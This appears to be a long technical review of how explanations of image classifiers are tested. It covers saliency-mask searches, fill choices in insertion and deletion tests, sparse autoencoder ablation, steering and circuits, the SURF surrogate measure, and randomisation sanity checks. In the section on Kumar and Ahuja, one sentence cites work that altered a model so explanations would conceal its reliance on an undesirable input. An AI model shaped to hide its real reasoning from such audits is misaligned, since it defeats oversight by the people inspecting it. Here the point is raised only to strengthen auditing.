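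They then ran the same search on a completely black picture, which contains no evidence for any class. On six networks, including one vision transformer, the search still got the network to predict the requested class in 92.8% to 100% of cases. The search had created patterns out of the mask and the fill, even though EQO used a new random background colour at every step.

Zhang and McMillan tested whether the high insertion scores relied on the same internal signals as the original prediction. In a late layer of two convolutional networks, they switched off the channels whose removal halved the class probability on the whole image. EQO kept about 80% of its insertion score without those channels, while existing methods kept 36% to 46%. So EQO's masks mostly produced the right class through channels that mattered less for the original prediction.

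Their remedy blocks any search step that would push an activation further from its value on the original picture. With the strictest version, the black picture produced the requested class in only 0.1% of cases, and the insertion score on ResNet50 was still 0.590. A researcher could run the black-picture test on SEAMS too. Its random crops and rotations may limit the problem somewhat, and Zhang and McMillan expect that scoring masks with ROAD's fill may also help.

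### How much the fill contributes

SEAMS blurs most of the picture outside the mask. Trędowicz and colleagues tested how much their masks depend on the blur by replacing it with grey and running ViT-S/16 again.

| Picture | Class probability with blur | Class probability with grey |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten pictures | 0.934 | 0.682 |
| Spaniel | 0.932 | 0.341 |
| Coucal (a bird) | 1.000 | 0.261 |
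| Carousel | 0.968 | 0.967 |

The carousel mask works with either fill, but the spaniel and coucal masks work only with the blurred one, so their pixels alone are not enough. Trędowicz and colleagues consider the grey figures conservative because the search never used a plain grey fill, and they attribute the drop to losing the rough layout that the blur preserves. Both points are fair, but a user who sees only the mask will assume that the highlighted pixels produced the prediction. Running the model on the fully blurred image, with no mask, would show how much the blur contributes by itself.

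The fill also affects which method scores best. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) scored more than a dozen methods on ResNet50 with 11 fills, including single colours, noise, shuffled pixels and versions of the picture that keep only some of its frequencies. The methods' ranking on the deletion test changed greatly from one fill to another, and it was similarly unstable on a vision transformer.

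They trace the problem to something that happens even in a linear model. Suppose such a model multiplies two pixels by weights of 1 and 3 and adds the results, and the pixels have values of 0.9 and 0.2. Their contributions are 0.9 and 0.6. If the fill is zero, removing the first pixel lowers the score more, so a good map should rank it first. If the fill darkens each pixel by 0.1 instead, the score falls by 0.1 for the first pixel and 0.3 for the second, and the ranking reverses. With a zero fill, the best methods are those that rank pixels by value times weight, including integrated gradients and occlusion. With a fill that adds random noise, Picard and colleagues conclude that plain gradients are best, since only the weights matter. (Their noise is always positive, so it raises the score wherever the weight is positive. For plain gradients to win, the noise would have to lower the pixel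 values, but the best ranking would still depend on the weights alone.)

Insertion rankings looked much more stable on ResNet50, but worryingly, this was because insertion starts from a picture that is all fill. Whichever fill the test uses, insertion therefore favours methods that quickly make the picture resemble the training data again. Picard and colleagues measured how far each altered picture's activations were from those of the nearest training picture. About 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution pictures, while about 80% of the deletion score came from fairly ordinary ones. Ranking methods by insertion minus deletion did not help, because that ranking also changed with the fill.

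*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) found a similar reversal between types of model. The images were maps of defects in silicon wafers. With zero as the fill, a small vision transformer explained by its attention had a deletion score of 0.211, while three other models explained by Grad-CAM, a gradient method, scored between 0.432 and 0.525. With blur as the fill, the order of the models reversed.

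No obvious neutral fill exists to settle such disagreements. In the tests by Picard and colleagues, fills that removed more information also made the pictures more unusual. The network often gave a confident answer even when a picture was made entirely of fill, so a fill that looks empty to people can still be evidence for a class.

Filling the removed region more realistically can put the evidence back. Picard and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow around them. An image generator will fill the gap with snow whether the test removes the snow or the dog, so removing the dog increases the evidence for "husky". The blur in SEAMS carries a similar risk because blurred snow is still white. A mask on the dog could then preserve the classifier's answer and look sensible even though the answer depends mostly on the background.

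Picard and colleagues instead compute a fill for each model by searching for an image that brings the activations just before the final layer close to zero. This fill balanced removing information and staying familiar to the model better than the 11 standard fills did. However, it differs for every model, so comparing two models this way requires two different fills.

A simpler precaution is to repeat the test with several fills that have different flaws. Grey removes the snow but may produce an image unlike those the model was trained on. Blur looks more natural but leaves some of the snow's colour. The carousel mask passes the test with both fills, so it is much better evidence than the coucal mask.

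### Tiny pixel sets that mean nothing to people

The doubts about fills also affect how we interpret an older result. In 2020, Carter and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks were almost as accurate when given only 5% of each image's pixels, even though people could recognize little in those pixels, which they called overinterpretation. The remaining pixels keep their original values, unlike in an adversarial example, where someone alters pixels to mislead the network.

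On one view, such a subset is a faithful explanation even though it looks absurd. For thousands of pictures it had not seen in training, the network gave the same answer from a picture's subset as from the whole picture, and new networks trained on the subsets were also accurate. Carter and colleagues argue that the data set is partly at fault because it lets a network succeed with patterns that people would never use.

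The other view is that the result is an artifact of the test. A search that may choose any 5% of the pixels has an enormous number of options, and keeps whichever set the network scores highest on a mostly blank picture. The success of the new networks doesn't rule this out, because the positions of the remaining pixels can reveal the class, just as the shape of a hole can in ROAR. One could check this by giving every remaining pixel the same colour and training another network on the resulting images. If it were still accurate, much of the signal would be in the pixels' positions.

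Zhang and McMillan accept that a small part of an object can be a faithful explanation even if it leaves out the rest. They object when a high score no longer depends on the channels behind the original prediction. Their work suggests another way to decide which case applies, by switching off those channels while a CIFAR-10 network processes its 5% subsets. Carter and colleagues also reported that randomly dropping pixels during training reduced overinterpretation, so how a network handles missing pixels probably accounts for some of the effect.

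Until someone runs such tests, we know only that the plate and table pixels in the pizza photograph were enough for the model to predict "pizza" when the rest of the image was replaced with that fill. An engineer could still treat this as a warning that the model may rely on the background, and check by testing it on a photograph of the same table without a pizza.

### Adding sparse autoencoder features to a saliency map

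Pixel tests can also score explanations that use sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Han and colleagues, for instance, used insertion to measure how quickly patches restore an SAE feature. Šula (2026), in *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, went the other way and used SAE features to improve a saliency map for the class. The starting point is TransMM, a method that combines a transformer's attention with gradients to find the patches that matter. Šula's Feature-Gradient Attribution adjusts it in selected layers:

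1. Encode each patch's activation with an SAE to get the strength of every feature.
2. Multiply each strength by the gradient of the class score along that feature's direction.
3. Add up the products to get one number per patch.
4. Compare that number with the median over all patches, and turn the difference into a multiplier called a gate.
5. Multiply the attention paid to the patch by its gate, and continue with TransMM as usual.

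A typical patch gets a gate of 1, which changes nothing. If the maximum gate is 10, the other patches get gates between 0.1 and 10.

Šula tested this on a classifier that sorts chest X-rays into COVID-19, other pneumonia and healthy, using three pixel tests that all replace patches with the image's average value. Pixel flipping is deletion with patches. Faithfulness correlation removes random sets of 20 patches and checks whether the sum of their map values correlates with the change in the class score. SaCo removes groups of patches separately and checks whether groups with higher map values have larger effects. This avoids a weakness of deletion, which removes the low-ranked patches only after all the others. As a control, Šula shuffled the SAE's directions so that each feature had the wrong direction.

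| Test | TransMM alone | With SAE gates | With shuffled directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaCo (high is good) | 0.459 | 0.507 | 0.434 |
| Faithfulness correlation (high is good) | 0.309 | 0.442 | 0.319 |
| Pixel flipping (low is good) | 93.2 | 83.1 | 96.7 |

The gates improved all three scores on the X-rays, endoscopy pictures and ImageNet, although the pixel-flipping gain on endoscopy was not significant. Šula chose the layers and gate settings using the same three tests on separate pictures. This is a much milder form of training for the test than EQO's, because Šula tuned only a few settings and ran the final tests on new pictures.

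Šula concludes that the meaning of the features is essential, because shuffling their directions removed most of the gain. But the arithmetic doesn't support this. With the notation used earlier, the number for each patch is

sum over k of zₖ × (g · dₖ) = g · (Dz) = g · (x̂ − b)

Here zₖ is a feature's strength, dₖ is its direction and g is the gradient. The sum equals the gradient times the difference between the SAE's reconstruction of the activation and a fixed offset. Two SAEs with the same reconstruction and offset would therefore give identical gates, regardless of how they divide the activation into features or whether any feature means "lung" or "infection".

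Shuffling the directions also destroys the reconstruction. In the earlier example, the SAE rebuilt (3, 4) as 4.8 times the direction (0.6, 0.8), which is (2.88, 3.84). If a shuffle gives that feature the direction (1, 0), the result is (4.8, 0). The control therefore shows that accurate reconstruction matters, but not whether the features have to be meaningful. A better comparison would multiply the gradient by the original activation, without an SAE. The X-ray SAEs explained 91% to 94% of the variance in the layers used, so this might give results similar to those with the SAE.

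Looking at individual features still helps show what the gates do. On ImageNet, one feature active on fur lowered the map values on a giant panda's fur, and the map became less faithful by the pixel tests. Another feature, active on text and watermarks, often lowered the map values there. The gates change only the map, so this can't keep the model from using watermarks as a shortcut, although Šula suggests that it probably does. If the classifier relies on a watermark, a map that leaves it out looks more sensible but is less faithful.

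## Tests that change features or rebuild the output from them

To test whether a model uses a particular sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature, researchers change that feature's activation, run the model's remaining layers and see how the output changes. In an ablation, they set the feature to zero and leave the others alone. In steering, they raise or lower it. Hiding part of the picture can't isolate a single feature in this way, because blanking a patch of red leaves removes the colour, shape and texture together.

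### How ablation and steering work

Both follow the same steps, which Stevens and colleagues set out for vision transformers:

1. Run the model up to the SAE's layer and record the activation x.
2. Encode x to get the strength of every feature, and decode those strengths to get the reconstruction x̂.
3. Subtract x̂ from x to get the reconstruction error.
4. Multiply the strength of one feature by a number γ. A γ of 0 is an ablation, and a γ of 2 doubles the feature.
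5. Decode the changed strengths and add the reconstruction error back.
6. Run the remaining layers on the result and compare the output with the original one.

Gu and colleagues write the edit as one formula, where zₖ is the feature's strength and dₖ its direction:

new activation = x + (γ − 1) × zₖ × dₖ

The reconstruction error and the other features cancel out, so the edit moves the activation only along the edited feature's direction. The earlier activation (3, 4) shows what happens with and without the error. The SAE rebuilt it as (2.88, 3.84), using "red and leafy" at a strength of 4.8.

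| Edit | Error added back | Error left out |
|---|---|---|
| No change (γ = 1) | (3, 4) | (2.88, 3.84) |
| Ablation (γ = 0) | (0.12, 0.16) | (0, 0) |
| Doubling (γ = 2) | (5.88, 7.84) | (5.76, 7.68) |

Leaving out the SAE's reconstruction error changes the activation even when no feature is edited. Adding the error back avoids this but leaves part of the ablated feature in place, which is a smaller problem. The remaining (0.12, 0.16) points in the feature's direction because the SAE's sparsity penalty made it underestimate the feature's strength, so about 4% of the property is still there after the ablation.

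*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) avoids this problem with a form of ablation that measures how far the activation extends along a chosen direction and subtracts that amount, which here would be the full 5. The researchers wanted to stop words written over a picture from misleading a vision transformer. As a control, they made the same edit at an equal number of connections outside the part of the network they thought was responsible.

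Steering doesn't always test individual features. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) steers a vision model by multiplying all the active features by the same γ, decoding them, and subtracting the original reconstruction x̂. The result is (γ − 1) × (x̂ − b), where b is the SAE's fixed offset. As with Šula's gates, this result doesn't depend on how the SAE divides the activation into features, so better answers after such steering are not evidence that any single feature is real.

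### When an edit creates activations that never occur

Changing a feature can change the output a lot even if the model doesn't rely on that feature for ordinary pictures. Suppose the first number in an activation represents red, the second represents leaves, and the two are equal in every real picture. Model A outputs the first number. Model B outputs the first number plus ten times the difference between the two (first minus second). Since that difference is zero for every real picture, the models give the same outputs on all of them. If we start from (1, 1) and set the leaf feature to zero, model A still outputs 1, but model B's output jumps to 11. Model B does respond this way to (1, 0), but no real picture produces that activation.

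Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, object to deletion tests in general because a network can behave unpredictably on activations unlike any that real inputs produce. They cite earlier work in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs so that explanations would hide its dependence on an undesirable input. They add that nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly, since setting it to zero may leave some of it behind or disturb other concepts.

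For these reasons, Kumar and Ahuja avoid deletion tests. That seems too strict for SAE ablations, since zero is a normal strength for most features. But zero may be unusual for a particular kind of picture, as in the best-known vision example, where the "blue feathers" feature is ablated for a picture of a blue jay.

### Blue jays, sand and cars

Stevens and colleagues trained an SAE on patch activations from layer 11 of a 12-layer CLIP model. They also trained a simple classifier to identify bird species from the model's CLS vector, which it did with 79.9% accuracy on a data set of 200 species. They then selected part of a bird, found which features were active there, and suppressed one.

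| Picture | Suppressed feature | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | Blue feathers | Clark's nutcracker |
| Tropical kingbird | Yellow feathers | Gray kingbird |
| Canada warbler | Black necklace on the chest | Wilson's warbler |
| Purple finch | Red feathers | Field sparrow |

In each case the new answer is a similar bird without the suppressed marking. This is better evidence than a changed answer alone, because we can predict from the feature's name how the answer should change. However, a classifier is likely to output a similar bird whenever something lowers the score of its top answer. If Clark's nutcracker already ranked second, suppressing a feature for the beak might have given the same answer.

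To rule this out, we would need the original second choices and the results of suppressing other features that were equally active. Stevens and colleagues give neither. They present single examples that they found by exploring features by hand, and they report no success rate or comparison with random features. The examples show that an edit can have the effect we would expect from the feature's name, but they don't show how often this happens.

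They ran a similar test on DINOv2, with a classifier that labels every patch of a scene. Suppressing a "sand" feature on all patches changed the beach's labels to "earth, ground" and "water" and hardly changed other labels. Suppressing a car feature removed the cars and a van from the labels. Suppressing a bed feature changed the bedspread's label to "table" and the pillows' label to "pillow".

Stevens and colleagues take the stability of the other labels as evidence that the features are independent in practice. The formula above is a reason to be cautious about this inference. If suppressing a feature means setting it to zero, the edit does nothing to patches where the feature was already zero, so their labels could change only through the attention in the model's final layer. The software also allows negative strengths, which would change every patch and make the test more demanding.

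An edit can reliably change a model's answer without revealing what the edited feature represents. For this reason, Gu and colleagues turn edited activations back into pictures. To see how much these pictures help, they used the test mentioned earlier, in which a language model picks which of two photographs activates a feature more. They ran it for two vision models on each of four data sets.

Adding the edited pictures to the feature's top-activating photographs raised accuracy in seven of the eight cases, by 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points. In the eighth, DINOv3 on ImageNet, accuracy fell from 74.7% to 71.4%. Adding ordinary photographs that barely activated the feature raised accuracy in all eight cases, by 1.7 to 6.9 points. For naming a feature, photographs that barely activate it may therefore be more useful than edited pictures.

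### What vision SAE features can do

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, tested features on a wider range of tasks. They trained SAEs on the last-layer summary vectors of DINOv2, CLIP and a ResNet. Using ImageNet photographs, they trained one simple classifier on the original vectors and another on the SAE features, then tested both on other kinds of pictures. The table gives accuracy in percent, first for the original vectors and then for the SAE features.

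| Test pictures | DINOv2 | CLIP | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.2 → 83.8 | 79.7 → 81.9 | 80.1 → 78.3 |
| New photographs | 75.0 → 75.5 | 70.2 → 72.5 | 68.6 → 66.4 |
| Pencil sketches | 62.2 → 63.4 | 53.5 → 53.8 | 28.8 → 25.4 |
| Especially hard photographs | 58.2 → 61.8 | 42.1 → 39.6 | 5.0 → 2.6 |
| Paintings, cartoons and sculptures | 75.2 → 66.3 | 57.5 → 55.8 | 27.3 → 23.2 |

Olson and colleagues' results show that SAE features keep most of the information a classifier needs. The table doesn't really support their conclusion that the features improve generalisation to unfamiliar pictures. Below the ImageNet row, the features help in 5 of 12 comparisons and hurt in 7, and the largest change is DINOv2's loss of almost 9 points on artistic pictures.

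Some features also match general categories. For each feature, Olson and colleagues found the smallest category in WordNet, a database of word meanings, that contains every ImageNet class that activates the feature. They then computed the feature's coverage, which is the share of that category's classes that activate it. A feature active on three of the four classes under "whale", for example, has a coverage of 0.75. Across all 40 layers of DINOv2, 479 of the 491,520 SAE features (only about one in a thousand) had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 random directions and none of the model's original units. One late layer had features that exactly covered whales, woodwind instruments and warships.

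None of these tests changes anything inside the vision model. Because the new classifiers are separate from the model, the tests are evidence that the model represents certain concepts, but not that it uses them.

Olson and colleagues steered features in Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text, but they changed the part that reads the prompt. They named each feature by having another model describe how the steered pictures differed from the originals. To check the names, they used CLIP to measure how well pictures match text. The steered pictures had a similarity of 0.216 to the original prompt and 0.228 to the prompt plus the feature's name, a statistically significant difference over 100 pairs. But they don't report how well the unsteered pictures matched the longer prompt, so the extra word alone might account for some of the gain. Steering also reduced the pictures' similarity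 to the original prompt, from 0.264 to 0.216.

### Whether discovery scores predict the effect of an edit

Researchers often select features by scoring how closely their activity correlates with an outcome, then ablate or steer those features. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, October 2026) examined whether such scores predict the effects of these edits. Its experiments used four language models (GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) and no vision models.

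Models A and B illustrate the core of Guo and colleagues' main theorem. Any score computed only from activations and outputs on real inputs must be the same for both models, so it can't predict that removing leaves will change one output and not the other. Guo and colleagues proved this for correlations, differences between class averages and every other score of this kind. The theorem applies when the average edit points outside the variation found in real activations and nothing else known would rule out a model like B.

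The gradient provides the missing information because it measures how the output responds to small changes in any direction. Guo and colleagues predicted the effect of ablating a single feature in two ways. They used a straight line fitted to the feature's activity and the output across prompts, and the gradient estimate described earlier, which multiplies the feature's strength by the gradient along its direction. Among ablations that had an effect, the gradient estimate got the sign right in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, while the fitted line did so in 17% to 35%.

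The fitted line does worse than a coin toss partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong. The line used only the last position in the text, where many of the features were never active. A similar problem could arise in a vision transformer if someone scored features on the CLS token and then ablated them on the patches.

This is not the only explanation for the ranking results. In each of 28 comparisons, the researchers steered every feature in a group selected by a discovery method, using that feature's highest observed strength. The gradient estimate identified the feature with the largest effect 16 times, the discovery score 3 times and the slope of the fitted line once.

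When the researchers steered features by five times their highest observed strength, the actual effect differed from the gradient estimate by more than half for most features. The effects of strong steering can therefore be a poor guide to what a feature does at ordinary strengths.

Guo and colleagues also report that almost all of a typical steering edit lay outside the variation in activations across their test prompts. This is weak evidence that steering moves activations somewhere they never normally go, because each group had at most 11 prompts. Eleven points can vary in at most ten dimensions, and activations have hundreds or thousands, so nearly any edit would lie mostly outside that variation.

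The theorem doesn't depend on text, so it also applies to vision models, although the percentages may be different there.

### Rebuilding a vision transformer's computation

Adding the reconstruction error back hides how much the SAE missed, so researchers also run the remaining layers on the reconstruction alone. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) uses this test on language models to put an upper limit on the original model's average loss. In Llama-3-8B, the limits were tighter for later layers, where the SAE rebuilt the activations better and the rest of the model amplified the SAE's errors less. The paper's standard for a useful limit is low, since the limit only has to be lower than the loss of a model that gives every possible next word the same probability.

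*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* extends the idea to every layer of a vision transformer. Kim, Kim and colleagues trained SAEs on a supervised vision transformer, DINOv2 and CLIP. They labelled about 6,600 features by hand, 200 per layer in each model. The labels help people read the results, but the method uses all the SAE features.

The method builds a graph with a node for each feature, whose strength is averaged over all positions in the picture, and a node for the reconstruction error at each layer. Links between neighbouring layers show how much one feature affects the class score through another. The researchers estimate this effect by multiplying gradients by the difference between the feature's strength and its median. To find the main part of the graph, called a circuit, they start with the most important features in the last layer, then select the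 features in the previous layer that affect those most, and continue back to the first layer.

For a picture of a Granny Smith apple, a small circuit started with features for green in the early layers, then added features for round shapes at layer 6 and a feature for Granny Smith apples at layer 9.

The main test compares the class score from the circuit alone with the score from the whole graph:

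faithfulness = (score with only the circuit − score with nothing) ÷ (score with everything − score with nothing)

For example, if the three scores are 8, 2 and 10, faithfulness is 6 ÷ 8, or 75%. The table gives the average faithfulness over circuits of different sizes, for 1,500 ImageNet pictures. The neurons are the model's own units, which the researchers selected in the same way.

| Circuit | Supervised transformer | DINOv2 | CLIP |
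|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Selected neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Selected features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

The selected features do much better than either alternative, partly because of a correction for noisy gradients. Without the correction, the first model's score falls from 94.1% to 74.2%.

Two details make the scores look somewhat better than they are. Kim and colleagues cap faithfulness at 100%, so a circuit that raises the class score well above its original value counts as perfect. Circuits can also include reconstruction errors, so some of the score may come from information that no feature describes. One published circuit, for a feature active on the left side of objects, includes such an error.

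A second test removes the features selected for the circuit and keeps the rest. This eliminated more than 99% of the class score in all three models, but removing random features eliminated 78% to 90%, so the test hardly separates good circuits from bad ones.

The researchers also tested whether the links were real by ablating a circuit's features in one layer and measuring how much its features in later layers fell. They fell by about 54% on average, compared with 31% to 36% for random circuits. This is direct evidence of effects inside the model, though it suggests that roughly half of the input driving the later features comes from elsewhere. The graph also omits the attention steps, so it can show that one feature affects another but not how.

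The strongest evidence that the model uses a named feature comes from correcting a known mistake. Freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti on them, and the circuit for one such picture included a graffiti feature. Kim and colleagues ablated such features for seven classes with known misleading cues, then measured how well the class score separated pictures of the real object from pictures with only the cue. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separation rose from 0.854 to 0.904, close to the 0.917 of a method that analyses the whole training set. The features came from one picture per class, but ablating them also helped on other pictures.

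Overall ImageNet accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.8%. This small drop is limited reassurance, because seven classes out of 1,000 can account for at most 0.7 percentage points of overall accuracy.

### Predicting every class from the explanation

Kumar and Ahuja's alternative to deletion leaves the activations alone. It asks whether a simple rule, called a surrogate, can predict the model's output from the explanation. The explanation lists how strongly each concept is present and how important it is to each class. Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), combines them as follows:

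predicted score for a class = sum over concepts of (importance for that class × strength)

SURF has no parameters to train, and Kumar and Ahuja argue that its calculation is roughly the one a person does when reading such an explanation. Earlier measures first rebuilt the activation, in one case with an extra network of about a million trained parameters, and then ran the model's own last layer on it. A high score could reflect these extra steps more than the explanation.

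SURF reports two errors, averaged over pictures:

score error = average over classes of |model's score − predicted score|

probability error = ½ × sum over classes of |model's probability − predicted probability|

The scores are the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities. A probability error of 0.2 means that 20% of the total probability is on the wrong classes. Kumar and Ahuja use both because scores have no fixed scale and give every class equal weight, while probabilities mostly reflect the top class.

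To check the measures themselves, they made three explanations for a ResNet-50 that sorts pictures into 101 classes. The first used the exact weights of the model's last layer. The second kept the directions of those weights but gave them random importances, and the third used random directions and random importances. The table shows the probability error from SURF's surrogate and from the earlier surrogates used by the concept methods ICE and ConceptSHAP.

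| Explanation | SURF | ICE | ConceptSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random importances | 0.862 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random importances and directions | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.125 |

ICE's surrogate doesn't use the importances, so it gives a perfect result even when they are random. ConceptSHAP's surrogate does best on the entirely random explanation. Only SURF's error increases at each step, which is a useful minimum requirement. However, SURF's surrogate has the same form as the layer that supplied the exact explanation, so its zero error in the top row was guaranteed.

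Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods on the same network, with five concepts per class. The SAE had 505 features, of which 5 were active at a time. Top-1 agreement is how often the surrogate predicts the same class as the model. Rank correlation measures how similarly the two rank all 101 classes, where 1 means the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

| Method | Score error | Probability error | Top-1 agreement | Rank correlation |
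|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% | 0.366 |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% | 0.145 |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% | 0.068 |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% | 0.005 |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% | 0.002 |

The SAE is the most faithful by both SURF errors, and its top class almost always matches the model's. It still puts nearly a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes and gets much of the class order wrong. A made-up example with five classes shows how this can happen.

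| | Strawberry | Tomato | Apple | Cherry | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 90% | 5% | 3% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Surrogate | 70% | 8% | 5% | 2% | 15% |

Both have strawberry as the top class, but the probability error is 0.20, and the rank correlation is only 0.4 because "bus" moves from last place to second. With 101 classes, the top class matters even less to the correlation. A surrogate that always got the top class right but ordered the other 100 at random would have a rank correlation of about 0.03. The SAE's 0.366 is well above that, so its features carry some information about the other classes.

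Top-1 agreement is also a weak test. In the earlier check with random importances, SURF's surrogate still agreed with the model on 97.5% of pictures.

How much the other errors matter depends on the question. Someone who asks why the model preferred strawberry to tomato needs the second class to be right as well. The order of the least likely classes may mean little, especially since this network was trained with label smoothing, which pushes the probabilities of all the wrong classes towards the same small value.

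The SAE's agreement was lower on two older convolutional networks, at 62.4% on VGG11 and 72.0% on InceptionV3, with probability errors of 0.567 and 0.226. On a vision transformer that estimates people's ages, the SAE's surrogate differed from the model by 3.67 years on average. These SAEs were very small compared with the one Stevens and colleagues used, which had 24,576 features. A larger SAE with more active features might do better, though on the ResNet-50 the errors stopped falling steadily as Kumar and Ahuja added concepts.

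An explanation can also pass SURF while giving the wrong cause, such as the earlier "red and leafy" feature for a model that ignores leaves. SURF uses only real activations, so it can't separate cues that always occur together, whereas ablation can do so only by creating activations that may never occur naturally.

SURF covers only the model's last layer, where each class score is a weighted sum of the activation's values, so a linear rule can be exact. Features in earlier layers pass through attention and other non-linear steps before the output, so a linear rule could fail even if the explanation listed the right features with the right strengths. Kumar and Ahuja leave those layers to future work. The "blue feathers" feature comes from patches one layer before the end, so SURF doesn't cover it.

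## Comparisons with randomised models, random features and repeated runs

Kumar and Ahuja tested their measure on explanations with random importances, which an older measure had scored as perfect. Researchers can use a similar control to test explanations themselves. If an explanation looks just as good after they randomise the model, or the part of the method that should learn from it, then looking good isn't evidence about the model. They can also rerun the method from a different random start, because an explanation that changes between runs depends partly on chance.

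### Saliency maps for networks that have learned nothing

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, made this control well known. They noticed that an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no model at all, produces pictures strikingly similar to some popular saliency maps. Their main test has four steps:

1. Compute the saliency map for a trained network.
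2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Continue layer by layer towards the input until no learned weights are left.
4. Compare each new map with the original, for example by correlating their pixel rankings.

Everything the network has learned is in its weights, so a saliency map that can help someone debug the network has to change when those weights are randomised. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map even when every weight was random.

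In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise the labels of its training pictures, but it can only guess on new ones. On handwritten digits, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the network's answer.

With integrated gradients and input × gradient, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been given random weights. The pixel ranking stayed similar when the comparison ignored plus and minus signs, but with the signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply a gradient term by the pixel values, so the picture itself remains visible in the mask. Here is input × gradient for two linear models and a picture of four pixels.

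| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Trained weights | 1 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| Map for the trained model | 0 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Random weights | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Map for the random model | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −1 |

Without the signs, both maps rank the pixels in the same order, by brightness. With the signs, the rank correlation is −0.4. Someone who looks only at the magnitudes in the maps would not notice that the second model has learned nothing.

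### How much a pass or a failure means

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the result depends on the pictures. If a picture contains one object on an empty background, a map has little else to highlight, whatever the model has learned. The researchers therefore made pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. They trained one network to recognise the shape in the picture and another to recognise the digit. Guided backpropagation now passed the test, because it highlighted the right object and its maps looked different from those for a random network. Plain gradients also passed.

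The earlier result still stands, because guided backpropagation's output didn't depend on the model's weights for ordinary photographs, which is where people use it. But a failure on one set of pictures doesn't show that a method's output is independent of the model for all pictures.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights make a network's output less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients. Noise has a low correlation with any other map, so a method may pass the test only because the randomised network's map is noisy. The result also depends on how the tester draws the random weights and compares the maps.

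Adebayo and colleagues present their tests as a minimum requirement, so failing is a reason to reject a method for tasks that depend on the model. Passing doesn't show that a method explains anything, because one that turned the network's weights into a random-looking pattern would also pass. Later papers sometimes conclude too much from a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the layer-by-layer test on its own maps and took the low similarity to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The test only shows that the regions depend on the weights in some way.

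### SEAMS with random weights, new runs and another architecture

Trędowicz and colleagues acknowledge that SEAMS masks can resemble the output of an edge detector. They randomised every weight in the network, ran the whole search again on 100 pictures, and compared the masks with those for the trained network. They also compared masks from five runs on the same network, and masks for ViT-S/16 with those for ConvNeXt-Tiny. Overlap is the area both masks cover divided by the area at least one covers, counting only pixels with a mask value above 0.5. The ranges are for the three outputs that SEAMS can preserve.

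| Masks compared | Correlation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16, different runs | 0.84 to 0.87 | 0.56 to 0.62 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, different runs | 0.83 to 0.87 | 0.52 to 0.60 |
| ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.27 to 0.33 | 0.12 to 0.13 |
| Trained and random weights | 0.278 | 0.042 |

The bottom row is good evidence that SEAMS isn't just detecting edges. However, the test is probably easy for a search method to pass. A network with random weights tends to give nearly the same output for every composite, so the search has little basis for keeping one pixel over another. Almost any mask for the trained network would then differ from the mask found for the random one.

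Masks from repeated runs agree closely, so the random distortions and crops have little effect on the final mask. Trędowicz and colleagues use this to argue that the low agreement between ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny comes from differences between the networks, not noise in the search. They conclude that different architectures rely on different visual evidence for the same prediction.

The correlation between the two architectures is about the same as that between a trained network and a random one. For class probabilities it is slightly lower, at 0.266. By this measure, a mask for ConvNeXt-Tiny predicts where ViT-S/16 finds its evidence no better than a mask for a random network does. Some of the shared correlation may come from the method. For example, random crops keep the middle of a picture visible more often than its edges, which could draw every mask towards the middle.

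The two trained networks do share some evidence, however. The overlap between their masks is three times as high as the overlap between masks from trained and random weights. It is also far above the roughly 0.007 expected by chance for masks covering 1.7% and 1.2% of a picture, the average budgets for a class probability.

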